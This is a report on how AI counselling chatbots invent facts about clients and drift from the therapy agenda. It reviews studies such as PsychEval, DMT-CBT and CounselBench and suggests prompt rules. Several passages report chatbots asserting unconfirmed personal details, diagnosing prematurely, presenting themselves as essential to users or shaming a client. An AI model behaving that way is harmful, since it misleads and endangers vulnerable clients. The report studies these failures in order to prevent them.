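# Keeping AI counselling chatbots on the clinical agenda: prompt rules against invented facts and off-topic drift

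## How counselling chatbots invent facts and lose the thread

Counselling chatbots are programs that hold written conversations with people about psychological difficulties. Some offer general emotional support, and others follow the steps of an established treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the links between a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Older chatbots relied on fixed rules or on small models with one narrow task. Newer ones write each reply with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 technical studies from 2020 to May 2024 and traced this change. The newer systems converse more flexibly but also produce false or irrelevant statements, and many services in use kept the older designs because they were predictable. Even so, *A scoping review on the mental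 health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 49% of users turned to language models for their mental health.

Making claims about the client that the client never mentioned and straying from the work of the session are especially serious faults in a chatbot that is supposed to deliver a therapy. Developers try to prevent both with written instructions that limit what the model may assume, restrict it to known facts about the client and keep it to a named stage of therapy.

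A hypothetical example shows both faults. Dana is working through a CBT programme with a chatbot, and today's session is meant to examine what she thinks when an email from her manager arrives. She writes that she hasn't opened his emails since a poor performance review. The chatbot replies warmly that her dread makes sense "after growing up with such a critical father", though Dana has never mentioned her father. She doesn't correct it, and writes that she is also sleeping badly. The chatbot then suggests less caffeine, a regular bedtime and a short evening walk. The tips are sensible, but the chatbot doesn't return to the emails.

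### Why a language model fills gaps

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, from which it acquires statistical patterns about which words tend to follow which. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In this report, "counsellor model" means the model that writes the counsellor's side of the conversation.

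The text the model continues has several parts. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which the client does not see. It is often followed by a client record, which is stored information about the client that the system supplies to the model, and then by the conversation so far. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of the unwanted effects of stored memories, writes the simplest arrangement as p = [M ‖ q], where the prompt p is the list of remembered statements M with the user's current message q joined to the end. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. The model can draw only on this text and the general patterns from its training.

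That is enough to explain why the chatbot invented Dana's father. Writing about people who dread criticism at work often mentions a critical parent, so a sentence about one is a likely continuation. The model calculates only likelihood, with no separate step to check the sentence against Dana's own words. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) makes the general point that the truth of a model's output depends on facts about the situation that a generic model cannot reach. Once the father is in the transcript, the next reply builds on text that includes him, so one invention can support another.

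Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the hazards of chatbots for individual users, lists several causes: errors in the training text, a later phase of training that rewards replies human raters like, and randomness in word choice. It also cites researchers who think no method can remove hallucinations completely. Rewarding replies that raters like seems particularly relevant to counselling, where a reply that appears to understand Dana better than her words allow may well come across as empathy.

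### Why therapy keeps an agenda

Structured therapy has less room to wander than a conversation with a friend, because each step uses what the previous one produced. *DMT-CBT* (2026), a research system that simulates courses of CBT, follows a typical plan of six sessions. The counsellor first collects the client's history and agrees on aims, then turns to concrete problems and explains how thoughts affect feelings. The third session tests the client's automatic thoughts, the quick judgements that come up in a difficult moment. The fourth deals with the rules behind those thoughts, the fifth with core beliefs about the self, and the last prepares the client for relapse. Each session moves through assessment, intervention and summary, and homework links it to the next.

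A stage is one such phase, with its own aims and permitted techniques. The session goal is the written aim and tasks for a single meeting. Both are based on the case formulation, which is the counsellor's working explanation of the client's difficulties. In CBT, the formulation can be a diagram with eight parts: relevant history, core beliefs, intermediate beliefs, coping strategies, situations, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours.

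*DMT-CBT* fills in the diagram for Mingshan, a fictional client whose first internship ended early after he repeatedly failed to finish his tasks. His automatic thought is "I am not capable in this company." That thought rests on a rule that only good performance at work can prove his value, and the rule rests on a core belief that he is incompetent. His history includes excellent school results and a feeling that he failed to meet his parents' expectations. A counsellor uses such a diagram to decide which belief to test and what evidence to look for, so an invented detail in the history box, such as a critical father, could misdirect several sessions.

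### What chatbots invent

The father is an invented client fact, meaning a statement about the client's life, feelings or earlier words that nothing the client said supports. The harm depends on how the client takes it. Some clients will notice and feel that nobody is listening. *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling* (2023) notes that hallucinations can spoil the user's experience even when the error exists only in the user's perception. Other clients may accept the invention, which seems worse. A distressed person looking for an explanation may adopt one offered in a kind and confident tone. Diel and colleagues report the concern that people are more inclined to trust a chatbot's errors when they are emotionally attached to it or when its design is human-like.

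A chatbot can also make false claims about earlier sessions because its notes are wrong. When it resumes after a week, it usually depends on notes that software made from the previous conversation, and errors can enter at that stage. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, describes how these systems fabricate, distort or lose information as they extract and update it. A false note then appears in later prompts as if it were established fact. The chatbot might congratulate Dana on homework she never did, or ask her to restart a thought record she finished last Tuesday. Either mistake would break the continuity that the treatment relies on, and the first might make her doubt her own memory.

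Invented health facts are the most familiar kind of invention. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) lists misattributed symptoms, made-up treatment protocols, wrong drug interactions and false predictions of recovery, and adds false reassurance and fabricated crisis procedures as dangers specific to therapy. These errors can lead directly to harm, as when someone changes a dose or looks for help from a service that does not exist. Clients are also badly placed to catch them. Dana knows whether her father was critical, but she probably does not know whether two medicines interact. A developer can check the interaction in a reference work, but has no such source for Dana's childhood.

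### How chatbots drift

Off-topic drift occurs when a chatbot gradually moves away from the session's goal, its permitted role or the current stage of therapy. It is harder to spot than an invented fact because each reply may be reasonable on its own.

The sleep tips are an example of topic drift. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a method for generating practice counselling dialogues, includes a list of pitfalls that clinicians helped to write, and one of them is introducing something and then jumping to a new topic in the next turn. This leaves work unfinished, and in Dana's case it also helped her avoid her emails, which was the problem she had come for help with.

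When a chatbot's role drifts, it stops guiding the user through exercises and starts acting as something else, perhaps a doctor or an indispensable companion. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test, describes AI counsellors that present themselves as essential to the user, and gives the example of one that calls a client careless and lazy for not preparing for an exam. The likely results are dependence and shame. *CARE-MH* (2026), another evaluation scheme, asks its raters to flag unlicensed medical or therapeutic advice. It also lets them answer "Unsure", which is sensible because a coping exercise can differ little from a treatment recommendation. A chatbot can also guide too little. *Graph2Counsel* warns against a counsellor who asks the client to suggest the technique.

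Stage drift means working in the wrong phase of treatment. If a chatbot tells Dana to open ten emails tonight before they have identified the thought that stops her, it has skipped the assessment that would show whether the exercise suits her. If the exercise goes badly, she may conclude that the therapy does not work. The opposite error is to keep offering calming exercises to someone who is ready to plan ahead. According to *PsychAgent* (2026), a proposal for a counsellor with structured memory, standard language models often fail to keep to a consistent course of therapy in long interactions.

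A chatbot can invent facts and drift off topic in the same reply, and some developers check for both together. The scoring sheet in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) records whether the counsellor spoke for the client, acted outside its instructions, rushed or introduced a new goal.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a good overall figure for how often chatbots invent facts, or hallucinate, when people ask about mental health. A review by Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 20 August 2026, covers 119 articles on the mental-health harms of chatbots, from searches that ended in November 2025. Twelve of its 32 conceptual papers name hallucination as a danger, but the reviewers conclude that it is unclear how likely hallucinations are in mental-health queries and how they affect the people who read them. The studies'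 methods are part of the reason. Of 29 papers on chatbots as mental-health support, 18 put prepared cases or test questions to a chatbot, which can reveal false replies but not whether a real person would have believed them. Only two studied patients' interactions with a chatbot.

The most careful count of invented health facts comes from Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*. They assembled 2,075 mental-health queries, each combining a type of asker, a clinical topic, a situation and an emotional tone. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each combination into a message of up to 300 words, and experts screened the messages for plausibility. They then put every query to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Three people independently labelled each reply, and a senior team settled their disagreements.

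Hallucinations, which the study defined as clinically incorrect statements or fabricated medical resources, appeared in 6.5% of all replies and 10.9% of replies to questions about medication. Omissions of clinically important content or safety guidance that the query called for were about twice as common, at 13.2% overall, and reached 36.2% for queries about crisis and suicide. Replies to those queries had a below-average hallucination rate (4.3%), so a developer who counted only hallucinations would have rated them as comparatively safe despite their dangerous omissions.

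Ni and colleagues also matched queries that led to hallucinations with similar ones that did not. The queries that led to hallucinations had longer and more complex descriptions of the situation, while the user's background made no detectable difference. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rated ambiguity and missing clinical details as the most marked features of the queries that led to hallucinations. That fits the idea that models invent facts where information is lacking, although fewer than half of the hallucination cases had a close enough match to be compared.

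These rates do not carry over to therapy. Each query was a single request for information, with no session goal, client record or second turn. The definition covers clinical content, so it would not have counted Dana's father. The rates also come from only one, ageing model. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a much lower rate, 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in machine-written medical text, but counting by sentence tends to give a lower rate than counting by reply. The same paper, from April 2026, found no hallucination benchmark specifically for therapeutic dialogue.

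*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on 81 emotional-support scenarios, with a language model playing the distressed user. Another language model acted as judge and checked the replies for places, times, events or outside conditions that the user had not supplied. When the models had no access to tools such as maps or weather reports, between 9% and 61% of their replies contained at least one such detail. The largest Qwen3 model did worst and the smallest did best. The largest made concrete claims more often, but that explains only part of the gap. Among replies with such claims, 71% of the largest model's contained an invention, compared with 11% of the smallest's. These percentages call for caution because they depend on how strict the judge model was, and they combine invented details about the user's life with invented details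 about the world around it.

*DMT-CBT* reports a test of memory for earlier sessions, using 600 simulated replies that each needed information from the previous session. Two judge models checked the replies for contradictions, invented past events and important omissions. When the counsellor model worked from a summary that another model had written after the session, one judge found errors in 54% of replies and the other in 42%. Even with notes that the system updated during the session, the figures were 38% and 34%. The test combines all three types of error, so the share of invention alone is unknown. It may also favour the running notes, since the reference answers came from structured session records of much the same kind.

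*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's advice matches the user's stage of recovery after a crisis. The researchers built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each with Gemma 4-31B, a Google model with a memory of past sessions. In two thirds of the runs, they inserted a crisis halfway through, which was suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. When the user never mentioned the crisis again, about 21% of recommendations came too early, for instance by urging long-term plans on someone who was still unsettled. When the user did mention it again, about 15% came too early. Advice could also lag behind recovery. After an anxiety crisis, 42% of the advice given to users who were ready for next steps, and who never mentioned the crisis again, was still short-term calming.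 The assistant was a general-purpose one, not a therapy chatbot, so the results show how a model paces its support without a treatment plan.

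## A worked example: the session-goal prompt in PsychEval

One way to keep a counsellor model on the agenda is to write the agenda before the session starts. In *PsychEval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this when they built a collection of simulated therapy courses for training and testing AI counsellors. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn 369 case reports from psychology journals into 2,798 written sessions. For each session, a model drew up a session goal from a treatment plan.

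The first version of the paper, from January 2026, includes the prompt for this step in an appendix, where the researchers wrote that it "significantly mitigates" hallucinations and off-topic deviations. That is a bold claim for a single prompt, since it covers both faults in Dana's session. The prompt's wording gives some reason to believe the claim, but the researchers did not report testing it.

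### From case report to session

A case report is a therapist's published account of one client's treatment. In *PsychEval*, a model first condenses the report into a profile of the client's background, present problem and formative experiences. The profile also has fields for particular schools of therapy, such as core beliefs for CBT.

The model uses the profile and the report to write a three-stage plan. The first stage assesses the client and sets aims, the second carries out the treatment, and the third consolidates progress and prepares the client for relapse. Courses average 7.6 sessions, with about four in the second stage.

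For each session, the plan lists a theme, some tasks, the clinical reasons for them and the profile facts the session should bring out. The session-goal prompt turns this entry into an agenda. Another prompt has the model pick 60 suitable techniques from a library of more than 4,500, and GPT-5 then writes the whole conversation. Afterwards, a model summarises the session, judges which goals the counsellor reached and updates the client's record with anything they disclosed. The next session goal draws on that record.

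The weakness of this procedure is that the case report contains the end of the story, so without some restriction the counsellor could bring up a childhood memory before the client reveals it in the fourth session. Pan and colleagues therefore impose a timeline constraint, which limits the counsellor in any session to what the client has disclosed up to that point. The system keeps two files. The simulated client, whose lines a language model writes, gets the full profile, and the counsellor gets the growing client record.

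### The prompt, line by line

The prompt is in Chinese. It starts by giving the model the role of a clinical supervisor who knows five schools of therapy. The model's job is to turn the plan's abstract tasks into a concrete agenda.

To write the session's agenda, the model receives the plan's entry for the session, the client record and summaries of earlier sessions. The plan's entry includes the facts that the session should bring out, so the model has them before the client mentions them. The prompt labels these facts "spoiler answers" and forbids the model to use them directly. The model must instead write an agenda for discovering them.

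For every task in the plan, the model must check whether the relevant fact is already known, using only the client record and the summaries. If the fact is missing, the model must word the agenda item as a first enquiry, such as finding out about the client's family background. If the fact is there, the item must refer back to what the client said and explore it further.

This check is the part of the prompt most likely to prevent an invented client fact. Dana's record would not mention her father, so the agenda could include asking about her family, but not discussing her father's criticism. However, the check applies only to the agenda. GPT-5 writes the replies later, under a different prompt, and could still invent a critical father while expressing sympathy, even if the agenda is correct.

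To keep the session on course, the prompt also requires the model to begin with a short greeting, take the tasks in the plan's order and use only techniques from the schools of therapy that the plan names for that session. If the previous session left a goal unfinished, that goal comes first.

The model does not choose the stage of therapy, because the plan has already assigned each session to one. The output has a "stage_title" field, but the model copies the session's theme into it. GPT-5 gets the stage name from a separate field in the dialogue prompt.

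The finished session goal consists of this title and a list of objectives. The list tends to be longer than the plan's, with an average of 7.6 objectives per session compared with 5.7 tasks or discussion points in the plan. Unfinished goals from earlier sessions probably explain some of the increase, but the model may also split tasks or add its own.

One line of the prompt works against the rest by allowing the model to make conservative assumptions where information is missing and requiring it to keep its reasoning out of the output. The prompt does not define "conservative". Once such an assumption is in the agenda, nothing distinguishes it from a fact the client disclosed.

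The prompt also has no instruction for a client who changes the subject. That instruction is in the dialogue prompt. Under it, the counsellor should avoid interrupting abruptly, acknowledge the feeling in the new topic, look for an emotional link to the session's main subject and use that link to lead the client back. With Dana, the counsellor might sympathise about her bad nights and ask whether the unopened emails are on her mind when she can't sleep, which would be much better than listing sleep tips.

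The simulations make this technique look easier than it is. The same prompt has the client wander off topic once or twice per session, always into a story with an emotional connection to the current topic, so there is always a link back to the agenda. Real clients also bring up things unrelated to the agenda, and some of those are more important than the agenda.

### What the counsellor may know about Client X

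Pan and colleagues illustrate the client profile with Client X, a 25-year-old postgraduate student. She is the second of three sisters from a rural family, and her parents often quarrel. Since term began, worsening family conflict has left her anxious and low, and she sometimes cries alone. The paper contains no treatment plan for her, but its rules would apply to her case roughly as follows.

| Fact in X's full profile | First session | Later session, after X has disclosed it |
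|---|---|---|
| She is in the second year of a postgraduate course and has two sisters | Unknown: the counsellor asks about her studies and family | Known: the counsellor uses it without asking again |
| Family conflict has made her anxious and low | Unknown: the counsellor asks what brings her to counselling | Known: the counsellor asks for a recent example |
| Her mother beat her as a child after her elder sister blamed her for something | Unknown: the counsellor does not allude to it | Known: the counsellor can ask how it affects her today |
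| She believes that any imperfection leads to rejection | Unknown: the plan reserves core beliefs for the second stage | Known: the counsellor can help her test the belief |

Suppose the counsellor says in the first session that it must have hurt X to take the blame for her sister. This is true according to the full profile, but X has said nothing to support it. To her, it is an invented client fact, and a disturbing one, because she would wonder how the counsellor knew.

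Even when the counsellor obeys the timeline constraint, the plan can still reflect foresight in a subtler way. If the next session will introduce an important new subject, the plan must end the current session with a task that prepares for it. The counsellor might ask X whether they could talk about her childhood next time. The question discloses nothing, but the plan includes it because the case report shows that her childhood matters. A chatbot with a new client has no such guide to which questions will be useful.

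### Rules against guessing and rules against gaps

The prompt that produces the client profile restricts the model to the case report. The model must not speculate, and it must leave a field empty if the report has no information for it. For the client's main problem, it must copy the report's own words.

Even this prompt requires some interpretation. In the CBT version, the model has to build a chain from formative experiences to automatic thoughts, much like the one in Mingshan's diagram. The prompt lets it fill in parts of the chain by "reasonable association" as long as it stays within the facts of the report. The prompt's sample chain begins with harsh parents who expect too much and ends with a student who thinks he has let them down. This is a plausible CBT formulation and very close to the story the chatbot made up about Dana.

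The planning rules are looser. Alongside the timeline constraint, Pan and colleagues set a completeness constraint that lets the model infer missing details logically. The January version of the planning prompt makes some of this inference mandatory. If the profile contains a pattern of behaviour that the case report does not mention, the model must fit it into the most suitable session, so that the counsellor explores and treats every pattern at some point.

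This rule is puzzling because the profile comes from the report. It may be meant for patterns that the report describes without saying when the therapist dealt with them, in which case it only affects the timetable. But it would also apply to a pattern that the model inferred while writing the profile. That guess would then become a treatment task in the plan, and the counsellor would receive it as part of the session goal.

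This is a sensible compromise for fictional therapy, because case reports leave out a great deal and a training dialogue needs a complete story. An extra detail about a simulated client harms nobody as long as later sessions are consistent with it. Using the same rule with real clients would amount to instructing the chatbot to invent facts about them.

The January appendix follows another client, Chen Yu, through most of the procedure, and his case shows how the rules can fail. He is a 19-year-old college student who avoids his classmates after being bullied at school. His plan for the third session lists a situation in which he has to speak in public and thinks that anything short of perfect would be terrible. His profile contains no such situation. The model may have taken it from the case report, which it also used for planning, or may have constructed it from an episode in the profile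 in which a teacher struck him in front of the class for failing to answer a question.

Chen Yu's plan also breaks a timing rule. The planning prompt bars core beliefs from the first stage, which covers his first two sessions. But the entry for the second session lists two core beliefs, including that he is doomed to a tragic life, and has the counsellor start correcting his negative view of himself.

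The session goal for Chen Yu's first meeting has a similar problem. It describes his difficulties with classmates, his poor sleep and his family structure as already known although, according to the appendix, the counsellor initially knows nothing about the client. In the dialogue that follows, the counsellor tells him that his name is on the registration form, but the seven inputs listed in the dialogue prompt don't include a registration form.

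One possible explanation is that the software entered some basic details in the client record before the first session, much as a clinic would collect them on a form. If it did not, the session-goal prompt failed at its main task in the example the researchers chose to print. A single case would not show how often this happens, but it would show that a clear written rule does not guarantee compliance.

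### One model writes both sides

The dialogue prompt makes leaks of this kind more likely because GPT-5 writes both the client's and the counsellor's lines, so a single prompt contains the full profile, the client record and the session goal. Its instructions forbid the counsellor to know or use anything in the full profile and require them to sound ignorant of a topic when first asking about it.

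Pan and colleagues describe the timeline constraint as "algorithmically enforced". Software can control which facts enter the client record, but it cannot hide the full profile from a model that needs it to write the client's answers. Because everything is in one prompt, the separation between the two roles depends on how well the model follows an instruction. It would be safer to use one model for the client and another for the counsellor, so that the full profile never appears in the counsellor's prompt.

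GPT-5 may not have followed every instruction. The printed dialogue prompt sets a minimum of 25 exchanges per session, but the sessions in the finished collection average 24.1 turns. This is weak evidence, because the printed prompt is for the first stage of one type of therapy and the other prompts may set a lower minimum.

The client record is better protected. After each session, a model extracts what the client disclosed, and its prompt strictly forbids adding anything. The prompt also tells the model to separate the client's life from the therapy itself. In one example, a client has written a letter to his father as homework and remembers that his father used to make him stand outside as punishment. The record should include the memory as part of his history, but not the letter.

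A further prompt tells the model to merge the new facts with the old ones and compare them with the full profile. If the new notes mention an older brother but the profile describes an only child, the model deletes the mention of him. It also deletes formative experiences that do not appear in the profile, which the prompt classes as hallucinations. However, it must not copy anything from the profile that the client has not yet disclosed.

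This comparison could catch many false notes, but it works only because the client is fictional. Nobody has a complete and correct profile of a real person. If Dana's record included a note that her father was critical, the software would have no such profile to check it against. The note might come from something Dana wrote or from the chatbot's own earlier reply, and the transcript would be the only way to tell which.

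### What the scores can show

Pan and colleagues compared their sessions with other collections of counselling dialogues, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the main judge to score the transcripts on questionnaires adapted from psychotherapy research. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers CBT skills such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, *PsychEval* scored 9.19 and the next best collection scored 4.47. On the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers the bond between client and counsellor and their agreement on goals and tasks, the scores were 7.26 and 6.16.

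These large gaps are weak evidence about the session-goal prompt because the collections differ in their clients, source material, number of sessions and the techniques available to the counsellor. *PsychEval* also had an advantage on the CBT scale because its dialogue prompt calls for frequent Socratic questions, which lead clients to examine their own beliefs, and for homework at the end of a session, both of which the scale rewards.

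The scoring has two further weaknesses in detecting invented facts. None of the scoring prompts in the January appendix has an item on whether the counsellor stated something the client had not said. The closest items cover whether the counsellor remembers earlier facts correctly. The judge model also received the client's profile with the transcript. If this was the full profile, a leaked fact would have looked accurate.

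The simulated clients' progress is not good evidence either. Their depression scores fall by an average of 0.45 points from one session to the next, which the researchers present as a realistic course of recovery. But some of this improvement is scripted, because the dialogue prompt instructs GPT-5 to show the client coping in a healthier way once the earlier summaries record a major insight.

The version of the paper published in July 2026 adds human ratings. Two raters independently assessed 231 sessions from 30 clients in a blind review. The main text calls them experts in psychological counselling, but the appendix describes them as graduate students with foundational knowledge of psychology. Their scores averaged 8.43 for consistency with the treatment goals and 8.32 for coherence, apparently out of ten. GPT-5 gave very similar scores, but it had written the sessions itself.

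The goal consistency score is the paper's best evidence about off-topic drift. It suggests that the finished sessions mostly keep to their plans, but it does not show why, because the raters saw the combined result of several measures. The dialogue prompt requires GPT-5 to work through every objective in order before ending the session, which would limit drift however the objectives were written. Psychology researchers also audited a random selection of dialogues and had weak passages regenerated or corrected by hand.

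An ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged, could separate them. The researchers could generate the same sessions twice, once with the session goal and once with only the plan's entry for that session. People who did not know which was which could then count the invented client facts and the off-topic turns. Neither version of the paper reports such a test or any count of invented facts.

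The July version drops the prompt and the sentence about its effect. It argues more modestly that models often hallucinate when they write whole sessions directly from raw case reports, and it presents the structured profile and plan as a remedy. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it.

Pan and colleagues intended to use their collection to develop a self-improving counsellor, and a later paper, *PsychAgent*, describes such a system. Its developers report that it outperformed general-purpose and psychology-specific models across several schools of therapy. They too leave evaluation in more realistic counselling settings to future work, along with stronger safety and privacy protections.

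Real clients would be a much harder test. The case reports behind *PsychEval* include few people who were acutely suicidal or highly resistant to treatment, and such clients are especially likely to depart from a prepared agenda. The simulated clients also hold back information until the counsellor reaches that topic on the agenda, whereas Dana might mention something important in her first message or refuse to discuss the emails.

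A developer could still reuse part of the prompt for a live chatbot. Without a case report, the chatbot can still check each agenda item against the client record and carry unfinished goals into the next session. The developer would have to remove the list of facts to discover, since nobody knows in advance what Dana will disclose. The permission to make assumptions would also have to go, since the chatbot can ask her about anything missing from the record.

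## Limiting the model to what the client has said

Suppose Dana writes, "I haven't opened his emails since the review." The counsellor model could reflect her words by saying, "You've been leaving his emails unread since the review." It could offer a guess and ask whether it fits, as in "I wonder if you expect more criticism when you see his name. Is that close, or is it something else?" Or it could state invented facts, such as "You're terrified that he'll fire you, just like your last boss did."

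Everything in the reflection comes from Dana's sentence, so it is safe but gives her little to work with. The guess goes beyond what she said, but she can correct it in a word. The assertion is harder to correct because it states two claims as fact. Only Dana can say whether she is terrified, and she has never mentioned a previous boss.

A rule such as "assume nothing about the client" would block the invented boss, but it would also block the guess, which is probably the most useful of these replies.

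### Why a ban on guessing fails

CBT works on thoughts that clients often haven't put into words. *DMT-CBT* therefore prompts its simulated clients to hint at their core beliefs but never state them, so the counsellor must work them out. A model that could only repeat Dana's statements would never get from the unopened emails to the thought that keeps her from opening them.

Ordinary empathy depends on inference too. Motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change, distinguishes simple reflections, which restate the client's words, from complex ones. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a complex reflection as one that conveys a deeper meaning or emotion the client implied.

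A workable rule can treat thoughts and feelings differently from events. A counsellor has good reason to guess at a thought, because the client may not be able to name it unaided. There is no such reason to guess whether Dana's last boss fired her, since she knows the answer and the chatbot can ask. A developer might write:

> State as fact only what the client has written. You may suggest one thought or feeling per reply, as a question that mentions the client's words it is based on. Ask about events, relationships and diagnoses, and never guess about them. Treat a suggestion as known only after the client confirms it in their own words.

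The last condition is there because a tired or polite client will say yes to almost anything. Limiting the model to one suggestion stops it from stacking guesses. A question can still contain an invented fact. "How did you cope after your last boss fired you?" assumes the firing happened, so a careful developer would also forbid questions that presuppose events the client hasn't confirmed.

### How chatbots behave without such rules

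For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, a study of general-purpose chatbots, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) presented the same two scripted clients to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. One client was torn between his girlfriend and his family, and the other described depression and social anxiety and then became suicidal. The chatbots, tested in the versions available in May 2024, included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika. Two raters coded what each reply did.

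On average, the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The chatbots also wrote more, about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393, so per hundred words the therapists asked for elaboration roughly seven times as often.

The therapists then read transcripts from three of the chatbots and criticised the chatbots for asking too few questions. One objected to a companion chatbot's optimism about the relationship because the chatbot had "no idea if he met her last week" or had been with her for years. Another thought the same chatbot had judged the girlfriend unfairly, since it had heard only one side.

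They disagreed about Replika's statement, after only two messages, that the client seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety. About half accepted the wording because it described symptoms without telling the client that he had a disorder. The others still took it as a diagnosis. One of them, reading a similar remark by ChatGPT, imagined the client asking, "how do you know I have social anxiety?" Replika's phrase "it sounds like" marked the claim as a guess, but the chatbot went straight on to therapy and coping strategies without asking whether the guess was right.

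The study is limited as evidence about counselling chatbots because none of the chatbots it tested had a system prompt written for therapy. The scripted clients also sent the same next message regardless of the chatbot's reply, so good questions never got answers, and the study couldn't show whether the chatbots would have used the answers well.

*CounselBench* (2025) looks at unsupported assumptions more directly. A hundred mental health professionals contributed to it, producing 2,000 evaluations of answers to real counselling questions. Some answers came from language models and others from human therapists online. The evaluators explained their ratings in writing and marked the problem passages. From their comments the researchers drew up six types of failure:

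- recommending a specific medication
- suggesting specific therapy techniques
- speculating about medical symptoms
- being judgmental
- being apathetic
- relying on unsupported assumptions

Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke these failures. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, a university account of the research, unsupported assumptions were a problem for every model the evaluators rated. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, both now well behind the best available.

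An invented client fact could fall into more than one of these categories, since a model that speculates about a symptom is also assuming something about the person. The format probably also makes assumptions more likely. Each model had to answer a single message, while a chatbot in a real session can ask for missing details first. Giving a complete-looking answer to an incomplete story usually requires filling in some of those details.

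A rule that permits guesses also relies on the model to judge how much the evidence supports. *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on this with 13 sets of written tasks, such as naming the thinking error in a short statement or choosing a counselling strategy for a case. The researchers found a "restraint gap", meaning that the models' judgments were more specific or certain than the evidence allowed. Even strong models read too much into weak cues and added generic clinical assumptions. The researchers then trained a small model on the step from evidence to judgment, and it ranked best on average in their tests. This suggests that developers may need to train restraint into a model as well as ask for it in the prompt.

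### Asking instead of solving

A prompt can still change how often a model asks questions. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt they wrote, called LLM4CBT, with a GPT-4 model from January 2024. The prompt first gives the model the role of a professional therapist who elicits automatic thoughts. It then explains the downward arrow technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true, and supplies sample questions. Finally, it tells the model to reflect and normalise "rather than providing a solution".

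The researchers took 366 real counselling dialogues with 7,669 therapist utterances. For each utterance, they gave the model the client's preceding message and compared the type of reply it produced with the therapist's. With the LLM4CBT prompt, the model's reply matched the therapist's broad category, such as question, reflection or solution, 43.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% with a plain prompt. When replies were sorted into 13 narrower types, the match rates were 20.8% and 11.5%.

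The improvement is real, but the score is less impressive than it looks. In the study, 3,927 of the human utterances (51%) were questions, so a program that replied to every message with a question would have beaten LLM4CBT on the broad categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove quality, since several replies can suit the same message. GPT-4 also assigned the categories itself. To save money, the researchers showed the model only the client's latest message, so the test couldn't show whether the model remembered or contradicted facts from earlier in the conversation.

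Kim and colleagues also ran short conversations with simulated clients. When a client described washing his hands 20 times each morning, the plainly prompted model told him he had obsessive-compulsive disorder. With the LLM4CBT prompt, the model asked about the thoughts that went with the washing. It also stopped asking questions when another simulated client, who had post-traumatic stress disorder, said he wasn't ready to talk, and told him he could start whenever he was ready. Stopping matters with the downward arrow, which can confront people with painful beliefs before they are prepared. These few examples come from conversations of four exchanges, so they illustrate the prompt's effect but don't show how reliable it is.

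The parts of LLM4CBT that the researchers describe contain no explicit rule against inventing facts about the client. LLM4CBT still gives the chatbot less opportunity to invent them, because it asks Dana what she thought instead of suggesting thoughts she hasn't mentioned.

A chatbot can also make few unsupported guesses because it says very little. *DMT-CBT* tested replies to simulated clients whose facial expressions, described in text, conflicted with their words. According to one judge model's ratings, 3% of the system's replies contained unsupported claims about the client's hidden state, compared with 7% and 10% for two rival systems. But the system recognised the conflict in only 23% of cases, so it may have made fewer false claims partly because it missed the cues. A fair test of an assumption rule should count useful guesses as well as false ones.

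### Keeping a client record

A rule that limits the model to known facts needs a list of those facts. In a short conversation, the transcript can serve as that list, but a course of therapy soon produces more text than a developer may want to put into every prompt. The usual alternative is a client record, which software maintains by extracting, storing, retrieving and correcting facts.

In the extraction step, a model reads the latest part of the conversation and picks out facts about the client. *DMT-CBT* does this during the session. Its prompt lists the fields that matter at the current stage, such as the situation and the automatic thought, and the model must extract only those. If the conversation contains nothing new for a field, the model must output an empty string for that field.

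A model filling in a form may invent an answer if it has no acceptable way to report that it found nothing. The fifth session in *DMT-CBT*, for example, has a field for a childhood experience, and a model that had to fill it could easily make up a critical parent.

The prompt also forbids the model from reusing text from other fields. Suppose Dana's automatic thought is already recorded as "he thinks I'm useless", and the model is now looking for a core belief. Without this rule, it could reword the same entry as "I am useless". One remark would then fill two fields, and a later reader could take the second as independent support for the first.

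The storage step merges the new facts with the old. In the paper, the updated record is hₜ₊₁ = Φ(hₜ, Δhₜ), where hₜ is the record before the client's latest message, Δhₜ is what the model has just extracted, and Φ is the rule for combining them. The formula doesn't specify what else to store. A claim stored alone is hard to check later. Adding Dana's own words, the date and a label for guesses would let software or a clinician check where the claim came from.

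At the start of the next session, *DMT-CBT* retrieves the entries that fit the current stage, so a homework review draws on the homework entry. This keeps the prompt short, but a developer must make sure that the software retrieves each entry with its label. If it retrieves "expects criticism" without the note that this was a guess, the counsellor model will treat it as a fact.

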